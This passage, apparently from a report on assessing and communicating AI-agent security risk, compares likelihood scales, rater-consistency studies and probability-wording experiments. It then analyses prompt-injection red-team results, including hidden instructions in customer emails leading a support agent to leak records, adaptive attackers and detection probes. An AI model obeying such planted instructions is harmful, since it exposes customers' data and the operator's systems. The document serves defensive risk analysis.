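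The ratings from 0 to 9 are ordinal, so their products don't measure the size of a risk and can't show that the labels are wrong. If a team prints both the number and the label on a summary, readers may ask which is right, and the team won't be able to answer.

Moia and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are interpretations and that other analysts could reach different ones. They assumed in every scenario that the system was vulnerable, and they left out business impact because it varies between companies, so a company would need to rate its own deployment before using the scores. For their later analysis of specific deployments, they used only CVSS, which they found more objective.

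### What each method calls likelihood

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods use the word "likelihood", or something that stands in for it, for different quantities.

| Method | What stands for likelihood | Does it count existing controls? | Does it count how often people try? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE-AI | Ease of attack: resources, tools and expertise | Not in the definition | No |
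| MATRA | Fit between the attacker's skill and the route, and the chance of getting past controls | Yes | No |
| MITRE's investigation | Maturity, and how often a technique appears in the cases | No | No |
| CVSS 3.1 base score | Exploitability | Only as they affect the difficulty of the attack | No |
| OWASP Risk Rating | Average of eight factors | Partly, through detection and ease of exploitation | Indirectly, through motive, opportunity and the number of attackers |
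| OpenClaw's matrix | A label without a published definition | Unclear | Unclear |

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), the first method in the table, adapts the STRIDE checklist to AI. It rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A likelihood of 1 means an attack, such as tampering with a model's weights, needs significant resources and has no public tools. A 5 means automated tools exist and the attacker needs hardly any expertise, as with direct prompt injection. Products of 20 or more are critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium, and 5 or less low.

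In their worked example, a chatbot for a fictional company reads customers' emails, one of which contains hidden instructions. They rated the likelihood 4 and the impact 5, for a critical score of 20. (The caption to their matrix puts the critical level above 20, which would make this case high.) After they added defences and repeated their attacks, far fewer succeeded, so they lowered the likelihood to 2 and the score to 10, or medium.

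The lower rating is sensible, but it doesn't follow from their scale. The defences hadn't changed the tools available to attackers or the expertise they needed to send an email. Likelihood changed meaning between the two assessments, from how easy the attack is to attempt to how often it works. A leader who saw the score fall from 20 to 10 would have no way of knowing this. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the ratings rely heavily on the analyst's judgement, and they plan a study in which several assessors rate the same system.

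Methods that define likelihood differently can rank the same attacks in opposite orders, even when the analysts agree on every fact. For example, one attack might be possible for anyone with a free tool but earn the attacker nothing, while another might take a skilled team several weeks and yield a customer database they could sell. STRIDE-AI would give the easy attack a higher likelihood, but OWASP could rate the hard one higher because it counts motive as much as ease of exploitation. Neither scale includes a time period, so neither rating shows which attack is more likely to happen next year.

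### How AI developers rank harms

A company that buys its model from a large developer may not find better likelihood estimates in the developer's own risk documents. Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. These frameworks tend to start from fixed categories of harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and set thresholds for a model's capabilities or for the risk it poses. They also describe safeguards and, in some cases, conditions for pausing. They mostly sort harms by severity and by how close a model is to enabling them, and do not necessarily estimate how often the harms would occur.

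*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries. One criterion is that a company define its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Every company scores below 25% on this. The thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. These scores suggest that few developers, if any, publish a likelihood that a customer could put in a risk register, though they aren't a count of how many publish likelihoods. The framework with the score from 1 to 64 includes likelihood, but only as an ordinal rating.

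Even a developer that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would score only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, the lowest of the review's four areas. It would score 75% on governance. The reviewers suggest that companies can copy governance from other industries, whereas methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may still be in development. They scored written commitments, so a developer may have estimates it hasn't published.

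Even a complete framework would be of limited use to the booking company, because it would estimate the chance that someone uses the model to cause a catastrophe. That has little to do with whether a customer will use a support email to steal records.

### What a comparison of rankings can establish

OpenClaw's matrix contains two pairs of threats with the same likelihood and impact but different risk levels, which means the analysts applied an unstated rule or made a mistake. A team can check its own matrix for such inconsistencies in a few minutes, without any data on attacks, by sorting the rows by likelihood and impact. It can then correct any inconsistent level or write down the extra factor that justifies it.

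Disagreement between methods is harder to interpret. Both labels for exfiltration of user data can be correct under their own rules, because the rules measure different things. Deciding which label better reflects the risk would require knowing how many organisations with comparable systems suffered such a theft in a given year and what it cost them. None of these rankings contains that information. Adding another ranking wouldn't supply it, and neither would taking the majority view, because the analysts have so much in common.

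A security team can still use published rankings to find threats it has missed and arguments about particular controls. If it copies a rating, it should also copy the definition and date. Writing "MITRE considers this technique likely" would mislead a managing director when the accurate statement is "Researchers have made this technique work on our product, and we don't know how often criminals use it."

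## Experiments and surveys: how people rate risks and read the ratings

Moia and colleagues found that a team can rank the same attacks differently when it switches methods. Analysts using the same method also disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier scores. Executives may then misunderstand what a rating was meant to say. Researchers have measured both inconsistent scoring and misread ratings, though mostly for ordinary software flaws, climate reports and floods rather than attacks on AI systems.

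### Professionals scoring the same flaw

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had been scoring software flaws with CVSS for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant scored four security problems in real products. The researchers compared the answers on three of the eight ratings that make up a CVSS 3.1 score: the attacker's position, whether a user has to act, and scope (whether an attack affects anything beyond the component with the flaw).

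On scope, participants split roughly 60 to 40 for every flaw the researchers checked. With that split, the chance that two analysts picked at random will disagree is

$$2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.48$$

which is almost what they would get by tossing coins. One participant made the same comparison: "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses."

They disagreed just as much about whether stored cross-site scripting, where an attacker plants code in a web page that runs in every visitor's browser, requires user action. The correct answer under the CVSS guidance is yes, because the victim has to open the page, and 58% of participants gave that answer. The share was 76% when the victim also had to click a malicious link.

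An analyst's decision about whether a flaw requires user action can change its severity label. Under the CVSS formulas, a flaw that an attacker can easily exploit over a network without privileges, with a high loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, scores 9.8 (critical) if no user has to act and 8.8 (high) if one does. Analysts face the same decision when they score indirect prompt injection. If an employee asks an email assistant to summarise the inbox and the assistant reads a hidden instruction, one analyst could count the request as user action and another could call it normal use.

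Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same problems again, mixed with two that were new to them. The descriptions hadn't changed, but 68% of participants gave a different severity label to at least one of the repeated problems. Of the 118 repeated scores, 27 had a higher label than before and 24 had a lower one. A company that reviews its risk register every quarter could therefore see a risk drop from critical to high even though the system hadn't improved.

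These figures probably overstate the disagreement across software flaws in general, because Wunder and colleagues chose to study ratings that experienced users had called troublesome. For the follow-up, they also favoured flaws that had divided people the first time. But they also summarise an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, which used an older version of CVSS and flaws chosen mostly at random. In that survey, 38% of the scores had a different severity label from the one in the US National Vulnerability Database.

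### Experience, training and definitions

Studies disagree on whether experience improves ratings. *Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) tested 73 students and professionals on 30 flaws. According to Wunder and colleagues' summary, accuracy rose with years of work, and computer science students did worse than security students and professionals, whose scores still varied widely. Wunder and colleagues themselves found no effect of years spent using CVSS. In *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), experienced professionals had no clear advantage over students who specialised in security. Allodi and Cremonini concluded from that experiment that a person's particular skills, including knowledge of the system under study, mattered more than experience or formal education. A team rating an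 AI agent may therefore gain more from including the engineer who built it than from adding another senior analyst.

Definitions can help only if raters read them, and about 30% of Wunder and colleagues' participants had never opened the CVSS documentation. When asked what the availability rating covers, 57% included access to data, which the official guide excludes. Participants who consulted the documentation while scoring were more accurate by about 0.4 standard deviations, though this may be because careful people are more likely both to consult it and to score accurately. Official training made no measurable difference, but only 11 of the 196 participants had taken the course for the current version, too few to tell whether it works.

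Better definitions won't stop a rater who decides on the score first and then picks inputs to produce it. One participant admitted to arbitrarily choosing "physical" for the attacker's position to force a low score. An executive who sees only the final score can't detect this.

Adapting a general score to a particular company is also difficult. *Estimating the Assessment Difficulty of CVSS Environmental Metrics* describes an experiment in which 29 master's students found it significantly harder to apply the guidelines on a company's security requirements when the company's network was divided into segments.

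Raters also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. Wolters Kluwer cites research in which 75% of probability ratings fell on the middle three levels of a five-level matrix. An even spread would put 60% there, so the excess is moderate, but it makes tied ratings more common.

### What readers take "very likely" to mean

Even when analysts agree to write "very likely," readers will attach different numbers to it. *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?* describes a test by Sherman Kent, who asked about two dozen NATO officers to turn probability words into numbers. The officers, who were used to reading intelligence reports, agreed on some words, but their answers varied widely on others.

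Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, ran a larger test with 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community, 60% of them students. The volunteers read sentences from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which defines "very likely" as a probability above 90%. For each sentence, they gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the intended probability. Only 3% of readers without definitions gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%, compared with 6% of those who could open a table of definitions at any time. Wolters Kluwer reports that readers' estimates for the phrase ran from 43% to 99%.

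The IPCC's definitions may partly explain the misreadings, since "likely" means anything above 66% and so includes "very likely". But the public also consistently read the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. This happened in all 25 samples of a later study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages, which Budescu (2016) summarises in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives the public's average figure for "very likely" as 62%.

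Executives who read a risk summary in the same way will see a smaller gap between its largest and smallest risks than the team intended. The team can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment, because the meaning of a phrase also depends on the subject. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of medical studies, reports averages of 84% for "very likely" and 10% for "rare".

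### Printing the number beside the word

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ways of showing readers the definitions of probability terms. 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia, read statements from US intelligence reports in one of four formats. The researchers measured how far each reader's range for a term overlapped with the official one. If the official range for "very unlikely" is 5% to 20% and a reader answers 1% to 15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

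| Format | Average overlap with the official range | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 32% | 59% |
| Definitions behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| Definition appears when the reader points at the word | 40% | 65% |
| Range printed beside the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the readers with a link opened it, and those who did typically used it for only two of the eight statements. Readers of a risk summary would probably consult definitions in an appendix no more often, and executives are likely to have less patience than study volunteers.

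Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested whether a forecast needs a probability word such as "likely". They recruited 1,202 participants from an online panel in Canada and the US to read a forecast that used NATO's scale. Some saw "likely", some saw "likely" with its range of 60% to 90%, and some saw only the range. Both formats with numbers worked better than the word alone, and adding the word to the range brought no benefit.

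Words for low probabilities cause particular problems. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, best estimates of the probability meant by "unlikely" had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with about 13 for "likely". The European guidance document *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research in which people tended to associate "unlikely" with outcomes that never happen. In another experiment it describes, putting the number first, as in "20% chance (unlikely)", avoided this effect. An executive who reads only that a breach is "unlikely" might conclude that the company can ignore it. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* suggests that negative wording can also make readers doubt the evidence and think that experts disagree.

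Security teams may resist numbers because they look more scientific than the judgement behind them. Analysts in a Canadian intelligence unit had this worry when their director, Barnes, introduced scores out of ten beside probability words. Wintle and colleagues report that the analysts got used to the numbers over the trial's eight years, and that the change drew more attention to how they made their estimates. Readers may need less persuading, since Mandel and Irwin cite several studies in which people preferred to give probabilities in words but to receive them in numbers.

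All these experiments measure whether readers understand what the author meant. If a team guesses a 70% chance of an attack and every director reads it as 70%, the team has communicated its guess successfully, but the guess may still be wrong.

### How people read a risk matrix

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised trials with 2,699 members of the UK public. Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks in a five-by-five grid based on the UK's National Risk Register, where each likelihood category is about five times the one below. They then answered 18 questions that required comparing risks, such as which of two had fallen more.

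In the first trial, people with a standard matrix got 7.6 questions right on average, and people with a short paragraph of text got 7.2, a difference that could easily be chance. People with a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right averaged 7.75. Their advantage over text was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice.

In the second trial, half of the participants saw axis levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the other half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which reflect the fivefold steps. The average score was 7.6 with the ordinary labels and 10.4 with the new ones. To see why, suppose one control lowers the likelihood of a risk from the fifth level to the fourth, while another lowers a different risk from the third level to the first. With the ordinary labels, the second control seems to achieve more, because it moves the risk two levels. With the new labels,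 the first control takes off 500 points and the second only 24.

Most of the gain remained when the researchers excluded questions whose answers people could read off the new axis. The labels also worked without a grid. With a separate key, people who had the new labels in a paragraph of text scored 10.9, slightly more than the 10.3 for people with a standard matrix. Moving the explanations from the key onto the matrix's axes seemed to help people a little, but moving them into the text made it harder to use.

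Sutherland and Protopopescu's leaflet about this research, *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, recommends combining the new labels with the growing cells. People using that design still got about seven of the 18 questions wrong. It may also help less with people who already use matrices, since the format made no significant difference to that group in the first trial.

A team can use such labels only if its categories have these proportions. MATRA's don't, so printing 5 and 25 on its axes would mislead readers. A company that has defined its categories in percentages and dollars can print those figures instead.

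Colour may affect decisions too. *Color and Risk Evaluation*, a blog post, quotes the conclusions of Proto and colleagues, who ran randomised trials on coloured matrices in 2023. Some people preferred a control that changed a risk's colour, for example from red to yellow, even when another option was better, such as a larger reduction that stayed within red. The effect didn't appear consistently, so the evidence is preliminary. According to Sutherland and Protopopescu, it was strongest in people who were good with numbers, so finance committees may be especially prone to it. They advise against colour when the aim is to inform rather than persuade.

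### Whether matrices improve decisions

JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014) summarises a paper by the petroleum engineering researchers Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel. They could find no published scientific study showing that risk matrices improve risk-management decisions, although several standards bodies recommend them. They argued that, because the arithmetic has known flaws, the people who recommend matrices should have to prove that they improve decisions.

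Seven years later, Sutherland and colleagues still reported an absence of experiments on how people use and understand matrices. Their second trial gives matrices some support. Across easy and hard questions, people with a standard matrix got 14.0 out of 24 right, compared with 12.9 for people with text. A matrix might have a larger advantage with ten risks than with the one or two in these trials. But the participants answered questions about imaginary floods, with no budget to spend and no consequences for a poor choice. Better comprehension should help a board decide well, though these trials didn't track anyone's decisions.

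### What boards want from AI risk reports

Students and members of the public also differ from directors, who read risk reports regularly and can question the author. Surveys and interviews can reach directors, but they mostly record opinions. *AI-Proofing The Board and The C-suite* (Pearlson, 2025) cites a PwC survey in which 67% of security leaders said that generative AI had given attackers more ways in. PwC sells advice on such risks, and the figure shows only that security leaders see a larger problem, not whether their boards receive a useful account of it.

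Pearlson, a researcher at MIT, treated the design of an AI risk scorecard for boards as an open question in June 2025. The paper proposes research and invites companies to fund it and help shape its agenda. Its six categories of AI risk, which include privacy, security and reliability, are hypotheses adapted from an AI insurance company's protocol, so they aren't evidence of what directors have asked for. Pearlson also writes that risk managers understand the business but lack technical depth in AI, while technical teams move faster than risk managers can follow. Boards review risks quarterly, but AI development moves week by week. This mismatch supports tying reviews to changes in the system, as the booking company did when it required a review before the agent gets any new permission.

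*AI Is Turning CISOs Into Business-Risk Translators* (Poireault, 2026) describes a board meeting that Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, recalled at a conference in October. A chief information security officer (CISO) struggled to connect security to the business. The directors questioned whether the CISO understood how the company made money, and they lost confidence in the CISO's ability to protect it. Weatherford wants CISOs to explain the trade-offs of adopting AI, make clear which leader owns each risk, and bring a short plan with the resources it needs. This is one speaker's advice, and his employer profits when others adopt AI, but CyberRisk Alliance's list of questions also calls for a named owner.

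Even a large, neutral survey of directors wouldn't fully settle the page's design, because people don't always prefer the format they understand best. In Sutherland and colleagues' second trial, 42% of participants preferred the labels from 1 to 5 and 35% preferred the labels from 1 to 625, although the 1 to 625 labels gave much better results. But people who had worked with the new labels for a few minutes were about as likely to choose them as the old ones. A board that dislikes an unfamiliar format at first might accept it by the second meeting.

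### Page design that the experiments support

The simulation of the booking company's support agent gave a "one-in-four" chance of a loss and a "one in twenty" chance of a large one. Sutherland and colleagues dropped this format after their first trial, because more people misjudge which of two risks is larger when the second number varies. Pighin (2023) found that it can also lead people to choose an option with a worse expected value, though the effect vanished when the difference between the options grew. Percentages avoid the problem:

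> We estimate a 25% chance that a customer's email makes our AI agent leak records and costs us money next year. We estimate a 5% chance that the cost exceeds $1 million. If we block the agent's routes for sending data, we expect the 25% chance to fall to about 3%. These figures depend on our guess that customers will attempt this between one and ten times in the year.

This version contains no probability words, since numbers alone did as well as numbers paired with words in Mandel and Irwin's experiment. If company policy requires a label, it should come after the number, as in "25% (unlikely)". This version shows the control's effect as a change in the percentage and leaves out colours, which could make a small improvement look decisive. If the team prefers to give a range, it should print the range every time. Budescu would let authors narrow the standard range, for example to "likely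 (65%–75%)", when the evidence is good enough.

The booking company's original page is harder to fix because its "very high" comes from MATRA, which doesn't give the team a percentage to print. The team could spell out the grade as "If a customer tries this, we expect it to work, and the harm would be major." None of these experiments tested such sentences, so the team should try the page on a manager who hasn't seen it before. The team can ask which risk is the largest, how often the manager expects it to happen, and what would change if the company paid for the controls. If the manager gives a yearly figure for the "very high" risk, the manager has inferred a probability from the page that the team never estimated.

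Given the research on raters, the team can have two people rate each scenario separately, with the definitions printed on the form, and discuss any difference before the rating goes to leadership. If they can't agree, the page should give both ratings and the reason they differ. At the next review, the team should report that a risk has fallen only if it can name what changed, such as a new control or a test result, because a lower rating may only mean that the analyst felt more optimistic that day.

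## Attack tests: what a success rate says about likelihood

A team can check a likelihood rating by attacking the system and measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. If the booking company's engineers send the support agent 200 emails with hidden instructions and it follows the instructions in 4 of them, the rate is 2%. Unlike a rating of low or high, this figure comes from observation. But it measures only the chance that an attempt succeeds, for one kind of attacker and one configuration, not the chance that the company suffers a loss next year.

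### What the rate depends on

A stronger attacker succeeds more often against the same model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports a public competition in which 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. Gray Swan, the security company that organised the competition, also ran a benchmark (a standard set of tests) on that model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single "very strong" attack from the benchmark worked 4.7% of the time, about nine times as often.

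*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes between an attacker who controls content a model may later read and one who can send many queries and adjust them based on the responses. The booking company's malicious customer can do both by emailing the support agent repeatedly and reading its replies. If the engineers write all 200 test emails in advance and never revise them, they will probably underestimate what this customer can do.

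The success rate of attacks on the same model can also differ between products. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that none of 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its on-screen interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

Even the testers can mislabel the configuration they tested. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (the developer's published account of its tests on the model), Anthropic acknowledges that Gray Swan labelled some earlier runs "without thinking" when the model had been allowed to reason before it answered. In the new tests, safety filters also redirected roughly half of the coding runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the success rate reported for Fable 5.1 is partly that of Opus 4.8.

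### From a success rate to a yearly likelihood

Three quantities determine how often a company loses money to an attack: the number of attempts to expect in a year ($A$), the attack success rate ($p$) and the chance that a successful attack causes a business loss ($h$). In FAIR's terms, $A$ is threat event frequency and $p \times h$ is vulnerability. If losses occur independently and at a steady average rate, then

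$$P(\text{at least one loss in a year}) = 1 - e^{-A\,p\,h}$$

An attack test measures only $p$, and it may not fully measure vulnerability. Anthropic counts how often the model follows a planted instruction, but an agent can follow one without doing any damage, for instance by trying to send the records to an address that the company has blocked.

Suppose the support agent's success rate is 2% and a quarter of the successes lead to a loss. The result then depends on the number of attempts:

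| Attempts in a year | Chance of at least one loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

The company could measure the 2% very precisely and still not know which row it is in.

The team also needs to know who makes the attempts, since success rates differ between attackers. Suppose that each year 100 people email the agent an attack copied from the internet, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and two skilled customers each run a long campaign with a 30% chance of success. The copied attacks contribute 0.1 expected successes a year and the campaigns contribute 0.6. A team that counted only emails would conclude that the copied attacks were the main problem.

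### One attempt and a hundred attempts

If an attack succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A success rate that looks negligible for one email can be a serious risk when an attacker sends a hundred. But attempts on AI systems are rarely independent. The table compares the formula's predictions with published measurements for three models in Gray Swan's benchmarks and for Opus 4.6 operating a computer without safeguards. The figures come from The Decoder, VentureBeat and Anthropic.

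| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |

The formula's estimate is too high every time. The most likely reason is that an average rate combines easy and hard targets. If an attack never works on half of a company's tasks and works 2% of the time on the other half, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on one task, the chance of at least one success is 87% if the task is vulnerable and zero if it is immune. The average of those is 43%, but the formula gives 63%. A defence that detects a whole class of attacks has a similar effect, because attacks of that class all fail for the same reason.

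Learning, by contrast, raises the chance of a successful attack. If an attacker starts with a 1% success rate per attempt and learns enough from 50 failures to reach 2%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts rises from 63% to 78%. Attackers can also learn from one another. Gray Swan reports that a single attack from the competition worked, with minimal changes, in 21 of 41 scenarios and on 9 models, so a success against another agent can make the next attempt on the booking company's agent more likely to work.

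Dependence affects the size of a loss as well as its probability. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a 1% success rate, the average is ten compromised inboxes, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If they are independent, the attacker is almost certain to compromise a few. If every assistant reacts to the email in the same way, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that the attacker compromises all thousand. An executive would want to know which of these the company faces, but can't tell from the success rate alone.

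The same caution applies to layers of defence. Anthropic's coding agent checks incoming text for planted instructions and separately checks the actions the model is about to take. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the misses are independent, 1% of attacks get through both, but if both layers miss the same attacks, 10% get through.

### Results from the 2026 tests

Dziemian and colleagues describe one of the largest public sources of attack results, a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered coding, computer use and agents that call software tools. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan found that a model's family predicted its resistance much better than its general capability did,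 although the more capable Claude models did resist better (attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5). A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be more secure.

Gray Swan turned attacks from such competitions into the benchmark in the Fable 5.1 system card. It removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models, spread over 37 scenarios in which a success would cause irreversible harm, such as leaked data or an unintended payment. Anthropic reports these rates:

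| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These gaps are large, but the comparison isn't perfectly even. Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's general safety filters but without its defences against prompt injection. It tested the others through their public interfaces, which may include extra safeguards. Attacks from the competitions also tend to work best on the models that participants were attacking at the time, so Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison.

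The average for Fable 5.1 also combines uses with different rates. After 15 attempts, the rate was 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use.

For a second coding test, Gray Swan used Shade, an automated attacker that improves with practice. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer ones. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which flag anything that looks like a planted instruction in the text an agent retrieves. The results below are for models that reason before answering. "Scenarios" is the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

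| Model | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 does better than Opus 5 on the benchmark and much worse against Shade. A leader choosing between the two models would reach opposite conclusions from two tests in the same document.

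The measured benefit of the probes also depends on which column is used. For Fable 5.1, the probes cut successful attempts by 78% but vulnerable scenarios by only 42%. The 78% figure suits a company that expects a few casual attempts, while the 42% figure better suits one facing a determined attacker. A vendor selling the safeguard has an incentive to quote the 78% figure.

Small differences between low success rates mean little. When Sonnet 5 answered without reasoning first, the attack success rate was 0.15% without probes and 0.20% with them. At 8,000 attempts, those rates correspond to about 12 and 16 successes. That gap could easily be chance, and the probes are unlikely to have helped the attacker.

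### Why the figures go out of date

Developers replace their models every few months. VentureBeat reports a May 2026 test in which professional red-teamers attacked Claude Opus 4.8 as it used a web browser. They made ten attempts in each of 129 environments, and 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards. By July the newest model was Opus 5, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios. That result seems to describe Anthropic's own products with their safeguards on, so the two figures may not be comparable. Still, a risk register that used the May figure would have been out of date by August.

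The Fable 5.1 figures are also becoming outdated. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the replacement for Fable 5.1 on 9 November. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card.

The attacks also change, which can raise the measured rate of a model that hasn't changed. The Decoder gives Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts, while the later Fable 5.1 system card gives 4.8%. Between the two, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. It also changed which safety filters were on, but the new attacks probably explain most of the increase. Dziemian and colleagues plan quarterly updates for this reason. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the competition from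 late 2025 to August 2026, followed by a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on agents in commercial use.

A fixed set of attacks also understates what an adaptive attacker can do. Fable 5.1's attack success rate in coding was 0.3% after 15 attacks from the fixed benchmark, but a single attempt by Shade, which adapts its attacks to the target, succeeded 9.26% of the time. The scenarios differ, so the thirtyfold difference is only a rough guide. Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security, though its own browser test for recent models reuses attacks that testers first developed against Opus 4.7.

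Adaptive tests can instead overstate an attack's likelihood of success. Anthropic calls its setup "deliberately permissive", because real attackers usually don't know the target's configuration, and they risk detection with each attempt. The first reason is weaker for the booking company, because OpenClaw is open source and a customer could practise on their own copy without emailing the company.

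### The case for assuming that the attack succeeds

Some security specialists would leave the success rate out of the ranking. Van hamme and colleagues compare prompt injection to running an attacker's code on a computer. Defences can make prompt injection less likely but can't rule it out, and the damage depends on the agent's tools and permissions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. On this view, a team should assume an attacker can take control of the agent, then rank its systems by what the attacker could reach.

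Natanzi and Tang point out that the same malicious text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Anthropic suggests identifying the dangerous systems by checking whether an agent can both read private data and act on the user's behalf. A team can check this from the system's design in an afternoon, and the answer stays valid when a new model or attack appears, as long as nobody changes the permissions.

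But ranking by reach gives leaders no way to compare this risk with others. Suppose a hijacked agent could cost the company $2 million. If leaders assume one such loss a year, they could justify spending up to $2 million a year to prevent it. If the yearly chance is 1%, they could justify only $20,000 a year. A company with a limited budget also has to weigh this risk against ransomware and fraud. If it assumes that every attack succeeds, each will seem to justify spending the whole budget.

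A ranking by reach, like an attack mapping, leaves out exposure, so an agent that reads only the company's own manuals could tie with one that reads email from strangers. The ranking would also be the same whether the company chose a model that fails 1% of the time after 15 attempts or one that fails 53% of the time.

Defenders of the approach can fairly reply that a made-up frequency is no better than none. A break-even calculation avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose that blocking the agent's routes for sending data would cost $50,000 a year and prevent nearly all of the $2 million losses. The control pays for itself if the company would otherwise expect more than

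$$\frac{\$50{,}000}{\$2{,}000{,}000} = 0.025$$

losses a year. With the earlier assumptions of a 2% success rate and a one-in-four chance of harm, each attempt causes 0.005 losses on average, so the threshold is five attempts a year. The managing director doesn't need to know whether to expect 20 attempts or 200, only whether five is plausible for an agent that answers email from the public.

Assuming that an attack will succeed is probably the best way to decide what an agent may do, especially when removing a permission has little downside. The team can then remove access that nobody uses without waiting for a test. When a control is expensive or removes a function that people need, leaders should ask for at least a break-even figure.

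### Stating a test result in one line

A line such as "our AI agent is 98% secure against prompt injection" turns a 2% success rate into a promise about the future. An honest line names the attacker, the configuration, the outcome, the number of attempts and the date, then admits what the test could not measure. For the booking company, with invented results, it could read:

> On 3 December, with all safeguards on, our engineers' test emails extracted customer records in 4 of 200 attempts (2%). We don't know how often customers will try this attack.

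The count belongs there because it shows readers how small the test was. Even if the 200 attempts were independent, 4 successes would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 5%. If none of the 200 had worked, the line should read "none of 200 attempts" instead of "0%", since a true rate of up to 1.5% could also produce that result.

A company that hasn't tested its own system can quote the developer's figures, as long as it says whose they are. For a coding agent that runs on Fable 5.1:

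> In the developer's tests, a practised attacker succeeded in 2% of attempts with safeguards on. When allowed 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 18 of 40 scenarios. We have not tested our own setup.

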